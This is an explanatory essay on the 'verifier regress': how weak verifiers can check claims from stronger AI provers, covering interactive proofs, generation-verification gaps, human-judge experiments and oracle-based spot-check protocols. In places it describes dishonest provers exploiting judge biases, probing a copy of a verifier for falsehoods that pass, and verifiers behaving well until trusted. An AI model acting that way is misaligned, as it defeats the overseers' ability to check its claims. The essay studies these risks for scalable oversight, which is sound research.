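# The verifier regress: when checking a claim about the world requires knowledge of the world

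## What is the verifier regress?

The verifier regress arises when someone asks a question of a system that knows more than they do, such as a language model or a human specialist, and has to decide whether to believe the answer. Some answers are easy to check reliably, but judging many claims about the world takes knowledge of the subject, and a checker with that knowledge is another source whose answers someone has to check. Language models have made this an everyday problem because they increasingly supply arguments that their users could not have written. As Zhang, Foster and Sedoc observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), reading such an argument does not by itself tell the user whether to accept its conclusion.

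Computer scientists have studied the favourable cases since the 1980s as interactive proofs, which involve a prover and a verifier. The prover makes a claim and argues for it, but may be mistaken or dishonest. The verifier, which can be a person, a program or a model, decides whether to accept the claim. The verifier is normally much weaker than the prover.

### A check that needs no trust

Suppose a prover claims that 53 is the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, meaning the largest whole number that divides both without remainder. With the claim it sends two further numbers, 1 and −1. The verifier now does some arithmetic:

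- 212 = 4 × 53
- 159 = 3 × 53
- (1 × 212) + (−1 × 159) = 53

The first two lines show that 53 divides both numbers. The third rules out any larger common divisor, because a number that divides 212 and 159 must also divide their difference, 53, and so cannot be larger than 53. The claim is therefore true, even if the 1 and the −1 came from a liar or a lucky guess.

The verifier rejects false claims. If a prover claims 51, the check fails because 212 divided by 51 leaves a remainder of 8. If it claims 1, the division checks pass because 1 divides everything, but the prover cannot supply the two extra numbers, since adding and subtracting multiples of 212 and 159 gives only multiples of 53. The example comes from *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024), which counts the verifier's work as two multiplications, one addition and two divisions with remainder.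 Finding the divisor from scratch takes Euclid's algorithm, which repeats a division step until the remainder is zero.

This little check has the two properties that define a proof system. Completeness means that an honest prover can get the verifier to accept a true claim with high probability. Soundness means that no prover, whatever it says, can get the verifier to accept a false claim except with small probability. In symbols, let F\*(x) be the correct answer to a question x. In the version that Amit and colleagues use, an honest prover exists for which

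Pr[verifier accepts F\*(x)] = 1 for every x,

and for every prover, every x and every wrong answer y,

Pr[verifier accepts y] ≤ s,

where s is the soundness error. For the divisor check s is zero. Either property alone is worthless: a verifier that accepts everything is complete, and one that rejects everything is sound. The words "every prover" carry most of the weight, since they cover provers with unlimited computing power that have read the verifier's code. Amit and colleagues add a condition of economy. The verifier must do less work than the honest prover, because otherwise it could simply run the computation itself.

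### Where a fixed verifier is enough

Amit and colleagues use such verifiers to define Self-Proving Models. A person writes the verifier for one kind of problem and proves from its specification that its soundness error is small. Only the prover, a neural network, is trained. It learns to give an answer and then prove to the verifier that the answer is correct.

Soundness is the stronger guarantee because it holds for every input and every model. The network's ability to prove its answers holds only on average, over inputs from some distribution. If a model convinces the verifier on a share β of inputs, it is correct on a share of at least β − s. A sound verifier lets the user check individual answers, which a benchmark score does not. A model that scores 90 per cent on an algebra benchmark may still be wrong about the one question a student asks.

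In the experiment, Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer, with 6.3 million parameters, on the divisor problem for pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 unseen pairs. An ordinary version gave the right divisor 99.8 per cent of the time but offered no proof. A version trained on transcripts of interactions that the verifier had accepted was right 98.8 per cent of the time and proved its answer 60.3 per cent of the time. Further training, which rewarded the model whenever the verifier accepted its attempt, raised the proof rate to 78.3 per cent (the running text once gives 79.3). Training on transcripts that also showed the intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm gave the highest proof rate, 96.0 per cent.

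The model gave the right answer for 98.8% of pairs but could prove it for only 60.3%, so the verifier rejected a true claim on roughly 38 pairs in every hundred. An honest prover could have proved those answers. The user loses some useful answers this way but is never led to a false belief, because the verifier accepted no wrong divisor and could not have accepted one.

In theory, the framework applies to any problem with an interactive proof, which includes every yes-or-no question that a computer can settle with a reasonable amount of memory. But someone must first write the verifier. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), which trains its verifiers instead, identifies reliance on hand-crafted verifiers as the distinguishing feature of this line of work. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, by Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), likewise describes Self-Proving Models as covering computations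 that already have interactive proofs.

### A claim that no calculation settles

A different example is the sentence "drug A raises the blood level of drug B." This is a world claim, which means its truth depends on facts outside the text of the question, in this case what happens in the bodies of people who take both drugs. A verifier can't tell whether the sentence is true by parsing it, translating it or comparing it with other sentences. If the sentence is true, replacing B with a drug whose level A doesn't affect makes it false without changing its form.

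A prover can argue for the claim. It might reply that A blocks a certain liver enzyme, that this enzyme breaks down B, and that B therefore accumulates. The verifier could check the 1 and the −1 by multiplying them, but here it can see at most that the conclusion follows from the premises, and even that is doubtful, since the body may clear B by another route. Both premises are also world claims. A dishonest prover could write an equally tidy argument about two drugs that have no effect on each other, and a verifier with no access to the world could not tell the two arguments apart. Such a verifier provably cannot be both complete and sound for world claims.

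Some claims about the world can be checked mechanically, provided that the verifier already has a source it accepts. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an organiser checking a conference schedule for conflicts. The organiser has a fixed record of speakers and rooms, picks one of the schedule's J requirements at random and looks it up. If there is a conflict, the check exposes it with a probability of at least 1/J, whatever the prover says. The check relies on the records. A complete and accurate table of drug interactions would allow the same kind of check for drugs A and B, but someone would have to compile the table and establish that it was accurate.

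### The premises of the regress

The argument for the regress runs as follows.

1. Checking world claims takes broad knowledge of the world.
2. Only a large trained model or a human expert has such knowledge.
3. A verifier of that kind can err or deceive, just as the prover can.
4. So the verifier needs checking too, and the claim that it is reliable is itself a world claim.

Because of the last clause, one extra check becomes a chain of checks. Whether a model judges drug interactions correctly depends on how it behaves on cases nobody has given it yet, and nobody can calculate that from the sentence "this model is reliable". The first premise therefore applies to the claim that the model is reliable, too.

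The first premise is plausible as a general rule but may be too strong. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), an essay on generative AI in university mathematics, argues that oversight takes little competence where a quick check exists, but a great deal where people are most tempted to trust the machine and its errors are hardest to see. A student who can recite the formal definition of a limit but can't use it may struggle to judge an AI-generated argument that relies on it. This argument about students isn't based on measurements, and it leaves room for claims that are easier to recognise than to produce. The second premise depends on the word "broad", because a small table might cover a few hundred drugs, but a general-purpose prover makes claims about anything.

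Direct evidence supports the third premise. Zhang and colleagues cite findings that language models acting as judges agree well with human preferences overall, but favour answers because of their position, their length or the fact that the judge wrote them. A prover could exploit these biases. Zhang and colleagues therefore accept a model as a checker only if its chance of passing a false claim has an upper limit that holds for every strategy the prover might use. A good average score does not guarantee such a limit. Human verifiers are no better by default, because they misread, get tired and sometimes have a stake in the verdict.

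The worry is older than language models. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) collects statements of it from mathematicians and computer scientists under the heading "infinite regress of verifiers". Cristian Calude and co-authors, for example, point out that if the agent who checks a proof can make a mistake, another agent must check that agent, and so on until no agents are left. Yampolskiy concludes that adding verifiers raises the probability of being right but never makes it certain.

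His version also covers mathematical proofs, so in principle it applies even to the divisor check. It does little harm there because each step leaves less to check, from a neural network with millions of parameters down to five arithmetical operations that anyone can repeat on paper. With the drug claim, the task doesn't shrink, because whoever checks the verifier needs to know about both drugs and the verifier. A longer chain also doesn't by itself make the answer more likely to be right, since verifiers that learned from the same mistaken source will repeat the same mistake.

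*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), which uses the term "verifier regress", makes a bolder claim. It starts from a theorem in computability theory that no general procedure can decide, for every program, how that program will behave. From this it argues that an overseer strong enough to supervise a general AI system is as unverifiable as that system, and that any finite chain of overseers ends with one that has not been certified. The argument proves less than it seems to, because the theorem rules out only a single method that works for all programs. It leaves open proofs about particular programs, such as the divisor verifier. The theorem also concerns certainty, while a hospital that wants to know about drugs A and B would settle for a low, well-established error rate, which is the more modest aim that the four premises threaten.

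### Two costs

The regress takes away two things that are easily confused: the verifier's advantage over the prover and the user's reason to trust the verdict. Verification was meant to let a weak party check a strong one, but if judging a claim about drugs takes a model as knowledgeable as the prover, the user might as well have asked that model in the first place. Trust is also lost because a verdict supports a claim only as far as there is reason to believe the verifier.

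Either loss can occur without the other. If a senior pharmacist checks every answer from a model, the checks may be entirely trustworthy, but the hospital saves little because the pharmacist could have answered the questions unaided. If a small, cheap classifier from an unknown supplier does the checking, the hospital keeps the saving but has no reason to believe the verdicts. Anyone who proposes a way out of the regress should say which loss it repairs.

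### How a chain of verifiers can go on

Philosophers have long known about this kind of problem. *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, a Greek manual of scepticism written by Sextus Empiricus around 200 CE, lists several ways to bring someone to suspend judgement. Three of them are to show that a proof needs an endless series of further proofs, is circular, or rests on an unproved assumption. Similarly, a chain of verifiers can go on for ever, loop back on itself, or stop at a verifier that nothing checks.

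Some endless chains are harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* gives the example of the natural numbers, each of which has a successor. It contrasts them with a series in which every event is caused by an earlier one, which conflicts with the evidence that past time is finite. An endless chain of verifiers is like the series of events, because someone would have to build and run every verifier in the finite time before the patient takes the tablets. Each verifier's credibility also depends entirely on the next, so an endless chain has no original source of credibility.

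Verification is circular when two models verify each other, or when one verifies itself. Yampolskiy notes that a self-verifying verifier could contain an error that makes it wrongly report that it is correct. A larger circle of models may catch careless mistakes, but if all of them share a false belief, they will approve it just as they would a true one.

The remaining option is to stop. The source of truth on which a verdict finally rests is its anchor, which may be a measurement, a record or a proof checker. To the sceptic, every anchor is one more unproved hypothesis. Aristotle, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, concluded instead that some beliefs must stand without support from others, because circles and endless chains are implausible. His argument doesn't show how to tell a good anchor from a bad one, and anchors differ greatly in quality. The divisor claim stops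 at arithmetic that anyone can redo. The drug claim might stop at blood samples from volunteers who took both drugs, or at a specialist's reputation. The sceptic's three moves also depend on one another. *Agrippan Pyrrhonism and the Challenge of Disagreement* points out that, in Sextus's own account, none of them can force a suspension of judgement alone. A defender of verification therefore needs only one kind of anchor that holds.

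The proposed remedies are all attempts to find such a stop, but they differ in which premise they drop. Cross-examination and debate both drop the premise that the verifier needs broad knowledge. Cross-examination tests a prover's answers against each other and against what the questioner can check, so even someone who knows little may notice a contradiction. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, and each has a motive to expose the other's errors. Guan and colleagues object that debate assumes one of the two is truthful. Direct measurement relies on access instead of knowledge, since a laboratory can find the level of drug B in a blood sample without a theory of why it rose.

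Narrow trusted components, small tools that each check one kind of statement, are an answer to the second premise, since the knowledge need not sit in one large model or one expert. Ensembles of verifiers are an answer to the third. Any single verifier can err, but the approach relies on several not erring together. With track records, the verifier still needs checking, but not by another verifier with as much knowledge. A layperson might choose between two specialists in the same way, by looking at how their past predictions turned out. The weakness of this approach is deception, since a verifier with a reason to behave well while its record is accumulating may behave otherwise once people rely on it.

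## Does checking a fact take less knowledge than stating it?

Someone who can't name the capital of Australia may still pick Canberra from a list. If checking a claim generally takes less knowledge than producing it, a verifier could know less than the prover and still judge its answers, and the first premise of the regress would be false. Whether a verifier can do this depends on why checking is easier.

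### Calculation and recognition

Some answers can be checked by computation alone. To check a proposed greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, the verifier needs only arithmetic, with no prior knowledge of the two numbers. Most computer scientists believe that for many important problems finding a solution is much harder than checking one, although nobody has proved it.

Checking a fact can be easier than stating it because of how memory works. Psychologists distinguish recall, such as remembering a name, from recognition, such as picking the name from a list, and recognition is usually easier. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre argue in *The Future of Facts* (2026) that language models have a similar asymmetry. A model that verifies an answer only has to choose between "true" and "false", while a model that produces one has to build it piece by piece from its whole vocabulary and can go wrong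 at every step. Researchers call the difference in accuracy between the two tasks the generation-verification gap.

Recognizing a fact involves no calculation like the arithmetic used to check a divisor. A person who picks Canberra relies on having come across the name before, and without that can only guess.

To measure the gap, Davidson and colleagues compare two scores. The generation score is the average probability that the model gives the correct answer. For the verification score, let α be the share of proposed answers that are false. Then

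verification score = (1 − α) × Pr[accept a true answer] + α × Pr[reject a false answer].

A verifier that always gives the more common verdict scores the larger of α and 1 − α without any knowledge of the facts, so only a score above that baseline counts as evidence of knowledge. If one proposal in ten is false, a useful verifier has to score above 0.9. The experiments weight true and false answers equally, so guessing scores 0.5.

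The two probabilities in the formula resemble completeness and soundness, but the second is much weaker because it is an average over false answers that the experimenters chose. Which false answers they chose matters a good deal, since "Banana" is easier to reject as the capital of France than "London".

### Teaching models invented facts

Nobody knows how often a given real fact appeared in a language model's training data, so Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, 25 in each of six categories, including medicine, politics and religion. One was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. Each fact came in ten differently worded sentences. The researchers trained open models from four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2) on these sentences, using a small version of 3 to 4 billion parameters and a larger one of 11 to 14 billion from each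 family.

The models never saw the test questions during training. Some questions asked for the cure, while others proposed Hoibalbali and asked the model to judge that answer. The researchers worded the second kind in two ways, asking whether the answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, so that a tendency to agree would not raise a model's score. They also checked that the models had not started to accept Hoibalbali as a cure for any disease, including malaria.

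As the models acquired the facts in the first phase of training, verification improved before generation in every family and at both sizes. For a while, a model could verify facts well above chance but produce almost none of them. The gap between the two abilities then narrowed as both approached their ceiling, although the smallest Phi-4 model kept a gap throughout. The training loss, the error measure that developers watch, did not reveal these changes and could fall steadily while the gap opened and closed.

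The second phase continued the training on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences from Wikipedia. The models' ability to state the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and stabilized at a higher level. That level was higher still for larger models and for models that had trained longer on the invented facts beforehand.

In the third phase, the researchers rewrote every sentence about a fact so that it gave a new answer. The models switched cleanly to the new answer when they had to produce one, but when they had to verify answers, they accepted both the new one and the old one. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state and find it unsurprising, because nothing in the new sentences marked the old answer as wrong. Real updates often leave this out too. For example, a page announcing a new chief executive rarely adds that the previous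 one no longer holds the post.

The experiment used short, clean sentences, and the models were trained on them only after their main training, so it does not show how closely ordinary training follows the same pattern.

### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

To see whether large commercial models behave the same way, Davidson and colleagues asked about three kinds of events from 2002 to 2024 that receive different amounts of public coverage. Closing values of the S&P 500 share index get a lot, scores of NBA basketball games get less, and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery get almost none after the draw. The researchers kept the false versions close to the truth, moving index values by about 2 per cent, shifting basketball scores by 1 to 10 points and changing two of the five lottery numbers.

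The results fell into three regimes. The models could neither produce nor verify facts with the thinnest coverage. They could verify facts with somewhat more coverage but not reliably produce them, and they could do both for facts with plenty of coverage. Older events tended to fall into the first two regimes and recent ones into the third, with better-covered topics reaching the third regime for earlier years. Lottery numbers did not fully reach the third regime in any year. Google's Gemini models produced almost no correct draws from before 2010.

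Averaged over the three topics, with the models set to low reasoning effort, the rates were as follows.

| Model | Produces the correct answer | Accepts a true answer | Rejects a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
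| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.56 |

A model that often fails to state a fact can still choose fairly well between two proposed answers. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the score of a basketball game from 2013, and Alice is right. On games from that period, GPT 5.4 produced the correct score half the time, accepted a true score 80 per cent of the time and rejected a false one 88 per cent of the time. If the two verdicts are independent, it accepts Alice's score and rejects Bob's in 0.80 × 0.88, or about 70 per cent, of such disputes. It accepts only Bob's score in 2.4 per cent, accepts both in about 10 per cent and rejects both in the rest.

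More reasoning did not make up for missing knowledge. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort from low to medium, GPT 5.4 accepted more true answers (0.90 instead of 0.82) but rejected slightly fewer false ones (0.61 instead of 0.64). The mini version's rejection rate for false answers fell from 0.54 to 0.43. The extra reasoning mostly made these models more likely to accept answers, true or false. Gemini's larger models hardly changed.

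None of the models declined to verify a claim, even where some had declined to state the fact. When asked about a lottery draw from 2002, Gemini 3.1 Pro had no memory of the draw and guessed at what the questioner was doing. In one case it reasoned that such prompts usually copy a genuine record, and in another that the numbers were probably made up as a test.

### Familiar falsehoods

Checking a fact therefore takes less knowledge than stating it only if the verifier has already encountered the fact. A verifier can't recognise a correct claim about a drug that nobody had studied when the verifier was trained, just as it can't recognise the result of an old lottery draw.

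The advantage also shrinks as a model learns facts more thoroughly. Earlier researchers had found no gap on a benchmark of common factual questions, and Davidson and colleagues explain that the models had probably seen those facts so often that they could state them as reliably as check them. If so, the gap exists only for facts a model has partly learned, and further training changes which facts those are.

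The most serious limit for a verifier is that recognition tracks whether a claim is familiar, not whether it is true. All 150 facts in the training experiment were made up. For example, the models learned to confirm that Hoibalbali, a fictional drug, cures a fictional disease. If the same ten sentences had made false claims about a real drug, the test would still have counted the model's acceptance as a success.

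Song charts provide evidence of this outside the laboratory. Davidson and colleagues asked the commercial models which song held a given place on the Billboard Hot 100 in a given week, and offered as wrong answers either a random song from the top ten or the song that had held the same place a few weeks earlier or later. The models rejected the second kind less often because it was the right answer to a similar question. The odds of a rejection were roughly 40 per cent lower for both GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models did worst with songs from the week before or after.

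Suppose a reference work stated for years that drug A raises the blood level of drug B, then withdrew the statement after a better trial. A verifier trained on both versions might accept either. This would do no harm if the prover were honest, but a dishonest prover could pick whichever version served its purpose.

### What human judges bring with them

In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could talk with a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than unaided people or the model alone. The participants said they had cross-examined the model and asked it for specific facts. The result looked like early support for scalable oversight, the attempt to let weaker judges supervise stronger systems.

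In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined transcripts of the 399 available conversations on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge. Participants who ended with the right answer had sent the model 4.52 messages on average, and those who ended with the wrong one had sent 5.60. Each additional message was associated with 7 per cent lower odds of a correct answer, and people who sent no messages did best. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model, but not on QuALITY, a test about long stories that participants had no time to read in full.

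Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants on MMLU answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. As an invented example, suppose a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 four-option questions for certain. Guessing at the rest gives a total of about 47 correct. Suppose also that the model is right on 70 per cent of questions, both those the person knows and those they don't. If the person answers 30 and defers on 70, they get 30 + 49 = 79 right, which beats both the person and the model alone, without the person evaluating any arguments. If the model improves to 95 per cent, the same rule gives 96.5, and the gain over the model shrinks from 9 points to 1.5. The gain disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

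The transcripts don't prove that this happened, because hard questions would lead people to send more messages and make more mistakes whatever rule they followed. The rule also doesn't explain why people working with the model did better on QuALITY, where they had no knowledge of their own to contribute. In the earlier, longer version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) therefore claim only that knowledge the models lacked "likely contributed" to the good results.

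They then ran two experiments in which participants would have little such knowledge, using two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery or medicine, and Lojban, a constructed language. In the first, 192 people answered four questions each after talking with GPT-3.5, whose own answers were right 75 per cent of the time. Unaided, the participants got 55 per cent right, barely better than chance. After the conversation they got 71 per cent right, still significantly below the 75 per cent they would have scored by accepting all the model's answers. Those who first read the model's arguments for both answers scored 73 per cent, and the others 69.

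The second experiment gave the judges more time, more money and access to the internet. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each question, they read an answer by GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI tools. The answers were again right 75 per cent of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list, written by GPT-4, of points to investigate. The lists didn't help. Freelancers who had them got 73 per cent right and the others 74, a difference well within chance. Subject experts later reviewed the lists for the twelve questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, and judged that only 39 per cent of the suggested points would have steered a layperson towards the right answer.

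Doing research also made participants more confident in the model's answer, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. One participant found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and took that as support. Participants still moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, so their research had some value.

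Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested simple procedures on lay judges, and that we can learn little about scalable oversight in general from their results. The models they tested are also old, and newer ones know more, so a judge is less likely to know something the model doesn't. Their explanation fits a review of 106 earlier experiments that they cite, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). When people were better than the AI system at a task, the two together tended to do better than either alone, but when the system was better, the combination usually did worse than the system alone.

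### How much of the first premise survives

The premise that checking takes broad knowledge conflates how well a verifier must know each fact with how many facts it must know. The generation-verification gap eases only the first requirement, since a verifier doesn't need to know a fact as well as a prover does. A prover that makes claims about anything still needs a verifier that knows facts about everything, and compact models are poorly suited to this, as the figures for GPT 5.4 nano show.

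Even the large models fall far short of soundness. The false-pass rate, the probability that a single check passes a false claim, was 36 per cent for GPT 5.4 and 17 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers measured these rates on false answers that they had altered at random. A prover that could test many falsehoods on a copy of the verifier would submit one that passed, so its success rate could be far higher.

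The premise fails where the verifier knows something specific that the prover doesn't. A ward pharmacist who knows that a patient stopped taking drug A last week can reject a claim about that patient's treatment without being an expert on drug interactions in general. Access to sources may also substitute for some knowledge. Recchia and colleagues had ten further people answer the 48 questions using web search but no AI answers, and they averaged 73 per cent, about as good as GPT-4. Two of them scored close to 90 per cent, higher than all 106 participants who had seen the model's answers, while another two scored below 60. Ten people are too few to establish what made the difference. The premise therefore holds best for a verifier that must judge from memory whatever a prover chooses to claim, and less well for one that can look things up.

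## How much contact with the world does a sound verifier need?

A verifier can look facts up instead of knowing them, and proof theory can show how many lookups it needs, which is always at least one. A claim that rests on a million facts may require a few dozen lookups or nearly a million, depending on how it combines the facts.

### Two worlds, one conversation

Two possible worlds differ only in whether drug A raises the blood level of drug B. In both, a prover claims that it does, and the verifier knows nothing about either drug and can't consult any source.

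1. In the first world the claim is true. Completeness requires that an honest prover can get the verifier to accept it with high probability, say 90 per cent.
2. In the second world, a dishonest prover can give exactly the replies that the honest prover would have given in the first. It cites the same trials and the same liver enzyme, although the trials never took place.
3. The verifier's decision depends on the question, the prover's messages and the verifier's own random choices. These are the same in both worlds, so the verifier accepts 90 per cent of the time in the second world too.
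4. But the claim is false there, and soundness requires the verifier to accept it only rarely, say 10 per cent of the time at most.

The exact percentages don't matter. The verifier accepts with the same probability in both worlds, so it cannot be both complete and sound.

More intelligence, more computing power or a longer interrogation would not help the verifier, because none of them makes the two conversations differ. The verifier could catch a real liar who imitates an honest prover badly, but soundness has to hold for every prover, including one that imitates perfectly.

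A verifier needs knowledge of the world even to rely on a digital signature. If a laboratory signs its results and the prover can't forge the signature, the conversations in the two worlds differ. But the verifier still has to know which signature belongs to the laboratory and that the laboratory signs only true results. Anything the verifier remembers from its training or education also comes from contact with the world, which took place earlier.

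A similar argument shows how much contact some claims require. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 records of patients who took both drugs, and a prover claims that none of them had a bleed. The verifier may open any of the records but wants to open few. Compare the world in which all the records are clean with 1,000 others, in each of which a different single record shows a bleed. In any of these other worlds, a dishonest prover can say what it would say if all the records were clean, and the verifier can't detect the lie unless it opens the bad record. If it opens q records, its chance of finding the bad one, averaged over the 1,000 worlds, is q/1,000. A verifier that always accepts the true claim and accepts the false one at most a third of the time must therefore open at least 667 records, which is almost as many as it would need to open without the prover's help.

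Checking the opposite claim, that at least one patient had a bleed, takes a single lookup. An honest prover names the record and the verifier opens it. How much contact a verifier needs therefore depends on the form of the claim as well as its subject.

### Oracles and the classic theorem

Computer scientists model this kind of access as an oracle, a source of answers that anyone can query but nobody can look inside. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses oracles to represent human judgment or an external database such as the web. Guan and colleagues give the example of a language model that reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and reports which laws the company has broken. A legal expert could check the report by reading everything, but that would cost too much. The goal is a verifier that asks the expert far fewer questions than the full task would require.

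Formally, the task is a computation made up of logical steps (AND, OR and NOT) and oracle calls, which send a question to the oracle and return its answer for use in later steps. The prover and the verifier both have a description of the computation and can query the oracle.

The best-known theorem about interactive proofs, IP = PSPACE (1992), does not cover computations of this kind. It shows that one prover is enough for any yes-or-no question that a computer can settle with a reasonable amount of memory. The proof replaces logic with arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x AND y" becomes x × y, and "x OR y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas give the usual results for 0 and 1, but they also accept other numbers. For x = 7 and y = 3, the AND formula gives 21.

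The verifier uses these extra values to catch lies. A prover that lies about the formula must send a polynomial that differs from the true one, and two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points. The verifier therefore picks a number at random from a large range and compares the values there, which exposes the lie almost every time.

Now suppose the formula contains a call to an oracle that reports whether one drug raises the level of another. The computation identifies each drug by a string of 0s and 1s. The verifier's random check requires the oracle's answer for a "drug" whose code contains a 7, and no such answer exists. Invented answers would work only if they all lay on a single polynomial, and an arbitrary oracle provides no such polynomial, so the proof fails.

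A proof system relativises if it still works when the computation may query any oracle. According to Chen and colleagues, the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute holds that an interactive proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. This makes sense when the oracle is human judgment, since we can ask a lawyer questions but can't write the lawyer out as a formula. The requirement makes less sense for tasks such as checking a greatest common divisor, where the verifier doesn't need an oracle. Debate between two opposed provers relativises, which is a large part of its appeal.

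A succinct argument is a proof that takes far less work to check than the computation takes to run. With one prover, no such argument can cover every computation. In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) prove that none can cover computations that query a random oracle, whose answers are like coin tosses that someone made once and wrote down. This holds even if the prover and verifier interact, and even if soundness is required only against provers with limited computing power.

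Chen and colleagues give the intuition that if a computation makes many oracle calls and its output depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check every call. Suppose the question is whether the number of patients with a bleed is even. One misreported record among a million makes a right answer wrong, and the verifier has no indication of which record to check.

The impossibility result rules out a single efficient method for all such computations, but some of them may still have efficient methods. Random oracles are an extreme case, because knowing 999 of their answers gives no hint about the next one. Facts about drugs have more structure, since drugs that rely on the same enzyme often behave alike. Chen and colleagues therefore look for restrictions under which one prover is enough, and find one on the computation and one on the oracle.

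### Spot checks on a robust computation

The computation must be ε-robust, meaning that its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. A wrong answer may change the computation's later queries. The definition counts an answer to one of these later queries as wrong only if it is wrong for the query actually made.

Robustness helps the verifier because a dishonest prover has to misreport more than a fraction ε of the answers to make a false output look right. Random checks quickly find lies that are this frequent.

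1. The prover runs the whole computation and lists every question to the oracle with its answer. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which ties it to that list.
2. The prover shows, by an existing proof method that involves no oracle, that it knows a list with this fingerprint and that the computation produces the claimed output when it uses the answers on the list.
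3. The verifier picks some positions on the list at random. The prover reveals the entries there, with evidence that they match the fingerprint.
4. The verifier puts the same questions to the oracle and accepts only if all the answers agree.

The prover must give the fingerprint before the verifier picks positions. Otherwise, a dishonest prover could see which positions the verifier picked, answer those truthfully and lie everywhere else.

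Suppose that a false output requires more than 5 per cent of the answers to be wrong. A single random check misses the wrong answers with a probability of at most 0.95, and 60 independent checks all miss them with a probability of at most

0.95^60 ≈ 0.046.

Sixty checks therefore catch at least one wrong answer about 95 per cent of the time. The total number of oracle calls doesn't affect this rate, so 60 checks work as well for ten million calls as for ten thousand. The rate does depend on the share of answers the prover has to falsify, as the following figures show.

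| Share of answers that must be wrong for a false output | Random checks for a 95 per cent chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 14 |
| 10 per cent | 29 |
| 5 per cent | 59 |
| 1 per cent | 299 |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 |

The protocol uses 2/ε checks. When ε is 5 per cent, that is 40 checks, and there is about a 13 per cent chance that all of them miss. The verifier can reduce this chance by checking more positions.

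Because it relies on a cryptographic fingerprint, this protocol is sound only against provers with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also construct versions that are sound against any prover. If the computation makes its oracle calls in stages, these versions need more lookups, roughly in proportion to the number of stages. They save the expert more time than they save the verifier, whose own work grows with the number of oracle calls. With a million calls and 5 per cent robustness, that work includes a term of about 50,000 times the depth of the computation (the length of its longest chain of dependent steps).

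### Which claims are robust?

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption when the oracle stands for human judgment. People make mistakes, so an output that changes when a handful of their answers change would not mean much. They suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

Their own example, training a language model to write long legal contracts, shows how demanding the assumption is. A human would have to confirm the claim that every passage is correct. One bad clause in a contract of 1,000 passages makes that claim false, and a prover can hide it by misreporting a single judgment. The claim has the same structure as "none of these patients had a bleed", and the verifier has to look at most of the passages.

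Redundancy doesn't solve this. Suppose 101 readers judge each of the 1,000 passages, giving 101,000 judgments, and the majority decides. If all the readers reject the bad clause, a dishonest prover has to misreport only 51 of their judgments, or 0.05 per cent of the total, to get it past the majority. The verifier would need about 5,900 random checks to catch one of these lies 95 per cent of the time, while asking one reader about each passage would take 1,000. Asking several people protects against a reader's mistakes, but it does little against a prover who can choose where to lie.

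A looser claim, such as "at least 90 per cent of the passages are correct", can be robust. If half the passages are wrong, a prover has to misreport 40 per cent of the judgments to support that claim, and ten checks will almost certainly catch at least one false report. But if 89 per cent of a contract's passages are correct, the prover has to misreport only a few. A client may also want to know about the one clause that could ruin them, even if the rest of the contract is good.

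Spot checks are therefore best suited to claims about majorities, averages and broad tendencies that hold by a clear margin. For example, they can suit the claim that drug A raises the level of drug B in most patients, but not the claim that drug A never causes a dangerous rise. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic oversight tasks satisfy their assumption.

### An oracle that answers impossible questions

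Because the restriction is on the oracle, the computation can be arbitrarily fragile. The oracle must be a low-degree polynomial that can be queried at every point where it is defined. It therefore supplies exactly the values that the classic theorem needed and an ordinary oracle could not provide.

For example, suppose a database has two entries, "yes" at position 0 and "no" at position 1. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the line 1 − x passes through both. At position 7, which the database doesn't contain, the line has the value −6. If a liar changes the second entry to "yes", the line through the two points has the value 1 everywhere. The true and false lines agree only at position 0, so checking any other position reveals the change.

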